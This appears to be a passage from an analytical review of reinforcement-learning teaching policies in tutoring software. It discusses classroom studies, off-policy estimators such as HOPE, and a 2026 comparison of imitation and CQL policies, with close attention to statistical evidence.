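An adaptive policy for a fractions tutor looked much better than the standard order when simulated with the student model that produced it, but did no better with real students. When the team later simulated the policy with other student models, its advantage shrank under one and disappeared under another. Running these simulations first would have given the team good reason to doubt the policy before testing it in a class.

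Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the models are usually fitted to the same records and can all miss the same problem, such as students losing interest when the exercises become repetitive.

### Where learned policies have helped

By 2019, researchers had compared learned teaching policies with other ways of ordering activities in dozens of experiments, and in over half of them the learned policy did significantly better. If learned policies made no difference, only about one experiment in 40 should show a significant advantage for them at the usual threshold. However, researchers may have left some failures unpublished. The baselines also varied, and a random order is easier to beat than a good teacher's plan.

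Learned policies did best when psychological theory limited what the algorithm had to learn. In a 1972 experiment with German vocabulary, for example, Richard Atkinson assumed that each word is unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and that students forget only words in the temporary state. The program then presented the words most likely to become permanently learned. On a test a week later, students taught this way knew 79% of the words, compared with 58% for students who chose their own words and 38% for those who saw words in random order.

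Atkinson's model had only three states per word, so he needed little data to fit it. Its assumptions would describe algebra poorly, because one algebra skill depends on another. A policy based on theory therefore also needs testing on several student models.

Work has continued since then, and *Reinforcement Learning in Education: A Systematic Literature Review* (2025) covers 89 papers. The individual classroom experiments matter more, because the number of papers is weak evidence of how much students learn.

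### Children learning about volume

In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) used story-based software to teach primary-school children about volume. A learned policy chose what kind of support to give, such as a direct hint, a guiding question or encouragement. Nie's team later drew on this work for the simulated maths tutor they used to test repeated data splitting.

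In two studies, the children with the lowest pretest scores benefited most. The second study used a different population of students, and the policy performed similarly there. This makes the subgroup result more convincing than one found by searching through a single dataset.

Low scorers have the most room to improve, and some of them did worse than usual on the pretest and would score higher next time even without the adaptive tutor. The fair comparison is therefore with low scorers who did not have it. Ruan and colleagues also used tools for explaining neural networks to examine what the policy had learned, and teachers can check those findings against their own judgement.

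If a tutor logs the probability with which it chose each action, researchers can use offline evaluation to estimate how another policy would do for a subgroup such as low scorers. But the samples quickly become tiny. If a quarter of 200 children are low scorers and the effective sample size is 30% of that group, the estimate is about as precise as one from 15 children.

### Comparing predictions with a real class

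Gao and colleagues ran a rare direct test of off-policy evaluation in education. They learned three policies from six semesters of records from a probability tutor, then used these and an "expert" policy with students in the seventh semester. For each of ten problems, a policy chose whether the student would solve it alone, study a worked solution or solve it with the tutor. The reward was the learning gain between a test before the course and one after it.

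Nine existing estimators, including weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation, doubly robust estimation and MAGIC, failed to predict the best policy from the earlier records. One gave all four policies the same value. The others selected policies that they predicted would significantly outperform the expert policy, but those policies did not do so in the classroom.

The team's own estimator, HOPE, did identify the best policy. It starts by dividing each student's final gain $R_i$ among the problems that led to it, using a function $f$ that predicts a reward for each step:

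$$\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1} f(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right)^2$$

At steps where the choice of action seems to matter most, HOPE replaces the predicted reward with an average over similar moments in similar students' records. It then applies weighted importance sampling to the totals.

If the predicted rewards added up exactly to each student's recorded gain, HOPE would give the same result as ordinary weighted importance sampling, so its improvement must come from smoothing. Suppose two students worked in almost the same way, but one gained 0.5 and the other 0.1 because of luck on the final test. If the first student has a large weight, the ordinary estimate is close to 0.5. HOPE predicts about 0.3 for both, which reduces the effect of luck, but its estimate depends on a fitted model that can be biased.

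| Learning gain | HOPE's prediction | Classroom result |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy | 0.176 | 0.167 |
| Expert policy | 0.008 | 0.054 |
| Difference | 0.168 | 0.113 |

HOPE's prediction for the best policy was very close to the actual result, but it overstated that policy's advantage over the expert policy by about half because it underestimated the expert policy. The real difference between the two was only just significant (p = 0.04).

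A random guess among four policies would be right a quarter of the time, so one correct choice in one semester is encouraging but far from proof. Simplified versions of HOPE also chose correctly, including one that averaged over randomly chosen students instead of similar ones. The classroom test therefore gives little evidence that picking the right policy requires searching for similar students, although the search did make the predicted values more accurate. The more useful finding for an analyst is that the nine standard methods repeatedly and wrongly predicted a significant improvement over current teaching, even though the records came from the same course and software.

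### A different policy for each new student

All of these estimators are used to find the one policy that is best on average. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* instead chooses a policy for each student on arrival, when almost nothing is known about them. The method groups past students by how they behaved at the start, such as how many hints they asked for. It generates synthetic records to enlarge the small groups and uses importance sampling to estimate which policy would help each group most. A new student gets the policy chosen for the group they most resemble.

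The test used 1,148 past students of a probability tutor and 140 new ones. The software randomly assigned each new student one of four policies, and the researchers tracked which policies their method would have chosen. This resembles hospital comparisons of "concordant" care, except that random assignment determined whether a student's policy matched the recommendation.

The method found four groups. The gains below appear to be on a scale 100 times that of the previous table:

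| Group | Past students | New students | Past gain | Gain under the chosen policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | 30 | 1.9 | 17.7 (−1.7 to 37.1) |
| 2 | 678 | 92 | 0.7 | 13.6 (−5.2 to 32.4) |
| 3, rushed through the questions | 101 | 12 | −0.5 | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7) |
| 4, overused hints and made many mistakes | 24 | 6 | −1.5 | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3) |

The final exam included six harder problems that had no equivalent in the first one, so students may have learned something despite the low past gains.

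The largest gains were in the two weakest groups, where policies chosen by existing methods led to average losses of 11.7 and 19.9 points. But these groups together had only 18 new students. If the software spread its four policies evenly, about three students in group 3 and one or two in group 4 received the policy the method recommended. In the two large groups, the intervals include zero. The idea that struggling students are most sensitive to the choice of policy fits what Ruan and colleagues found with children, but there were too few students here to establish it.

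The reported overall improvement of 208% over the lecturer-designed policy is large partly because that policy's gain was so low, at 0.054 compared with 0.167 for the learned policy. For a student who scored 50% on the first exam, these gains correspond to final exam scores about 4 and 12 percentage points higher, respectively. The lecturer-designed policy picks at random among the three formats for each problem, so it is "expert" only in the sense that teaching experts designed the formats.

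Those two gains are the classroom results from HOPE, and the first is 209% higher than the second. The two studies also used the same course, the same 142 recorded features and the same mix of three learned policies and one expert policy. They probably share a test semester, so counting them as independent successes would be a mistake.

### Imitation against reward-seeking in one class

Islam compared the policies learned from 244 and 2,716 students in a probability tutor that a computer science course set as homework in spring 2026. Students in two groups chose the format of each problem, but a learned policy overrode any choice that differed from its own. One group's policy came from CQL, the conservative algorithm, trained on the larger dataset. The other group's came from an imitation method trained on the 244 students, who had chosen their own formats. A third group had no choice and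 received formats at random, again under the label "expert".

The imitation method makes some use of outcomes by giving more weight to the decisions of students who learned more. A student whose gain was one standard deviation above average counts about 20 times as much as one whose gain was one standard deviation below.

The course was finished by 104 students. Islam excluded 35 from the analysis because they had perfect pretest scores and could not improve. That left only 16 students in the random group, so Islam added 11 from the previous year's course.

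| | Imitation | CQL | Random formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Final test | 90.8% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| Test with new versions of familiar problems | 94.8% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Hours spent with the tutor | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

All three groups learned a significant amount. The imitation group had the highest average on every measure of learning, but none of the tests that compared all three groups at once was significant. The intervals for the differences between pairs, which follow from the published test statistics, are wide:

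| Comparison | New versions of familiar problems, points (95% interval) | Share of possible improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation vs CQL | 6.0 (−1.9 to 13.9) | 0.20 (−0.12 to 0.52) |
| Imitation vs random | 6.3 (−1.5 to 14.1) | 0.35 (0.03 to 0.68) |
| CQL vs random | 0.3 (−7.5 to 8.1) | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.47) |

The main result, that imitation beat CQL on the final test after adjustment for pretest scores, has a p-value of 0.048 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.096. The other four comparisons between the two policies did not reach significance, and all five measures come from the same few tests.

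The evidence that imitation beat random formats is stronger, with four of five one-sided tests significant. However, this comparison is not fully randomised, because 11 of the 27 students in the random group took the course a year earlier. Their pretest scores were similar, but other things about the course may have changed.

The lowest-scoring student in the random group also has a large effect on the comparison. The share of possible improvement is $(\text{post} - \text{pre})/(1 - \text{pre})$, so a student who falls from 90% to 60% scores −3. The lowest-scoring student had this score. Without that student, the group's average would rise from 0.33 to 0.46, removing about a third of its gap with the imitation group and most of its gap with the CQL group.

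A sample this small can reveal only large effects. If the true advantage of imitation over CQL is the observed 0.20, and results vary as much as they did within these two groups, a study would need about 70 analysed students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a two-sided test. If a third of students were excluded again, the study would need to recruit about 105 per group, or 210 in total. Recruiting that many from this course would take about two semesters, even with only these two groups. The present results are compatible with both a large benefit from imitation and a small disadvantage.

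These results show that a policy learned from 244 students can be safe enough to use in a course and compare well with one learned from 2,716. They provide no evidence that CQL, with its much larger dataset, taught better than random formats, though the intervals don't rule out a useful benefit.

### The two policies taught in very different ways

The CQL policy overrode students on 67% of their choices, compared with 28% for the imitation policy. Twelve of the 39 students in the CQL group were overruled on all ten problems, while 13 of the 39 in the imitation group never were. After the overrides, students received these formats:

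| Format | Imitation | CQL | Random formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem alone | 82% | 23% | 32% |
| Study a worked example | 16% | 77% | 35% |
| Solve it with the tutor | 2% | 0% | 32% |

The imitation group mostly solved problems, while the CQL group mostly read worked examples. A third of the class had perfect pretest scores, so worked examples may have been redundant for many students. The imitation policy may have done well simply because it assigned more practice.

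Students in the imitation group spent 37% longer with the tutor than those in the CQL group (p = 0.008). Islam interprets this as greater engagement, but the policies themselves could also have produced this difference, because solving a problem usually takes longer than reading its solution. The extra time could account for some of the higher scores, and Islam suggests that future studies give both groups the same amount of time.

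Islam argues that imitation respects students' choices better, and the override rates support this. Respecting choices matters apart from test scores, because a tutor that asks for a preference and then ignores it two times out of three offers little real choice. But a lower override rate doesn't show that a policy chooses well. Students in the imitation group already preferred to solve problems alone 62% of the time, so a policy that nearly always recommends this will usually match their preference.

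As with the vasopressin rule, the study did not compare the learned policy with a simple alternative that might work just as well. A group that always solved problems alone, with the same time limit as the others, would show whether the learned policy improves on plain practice.
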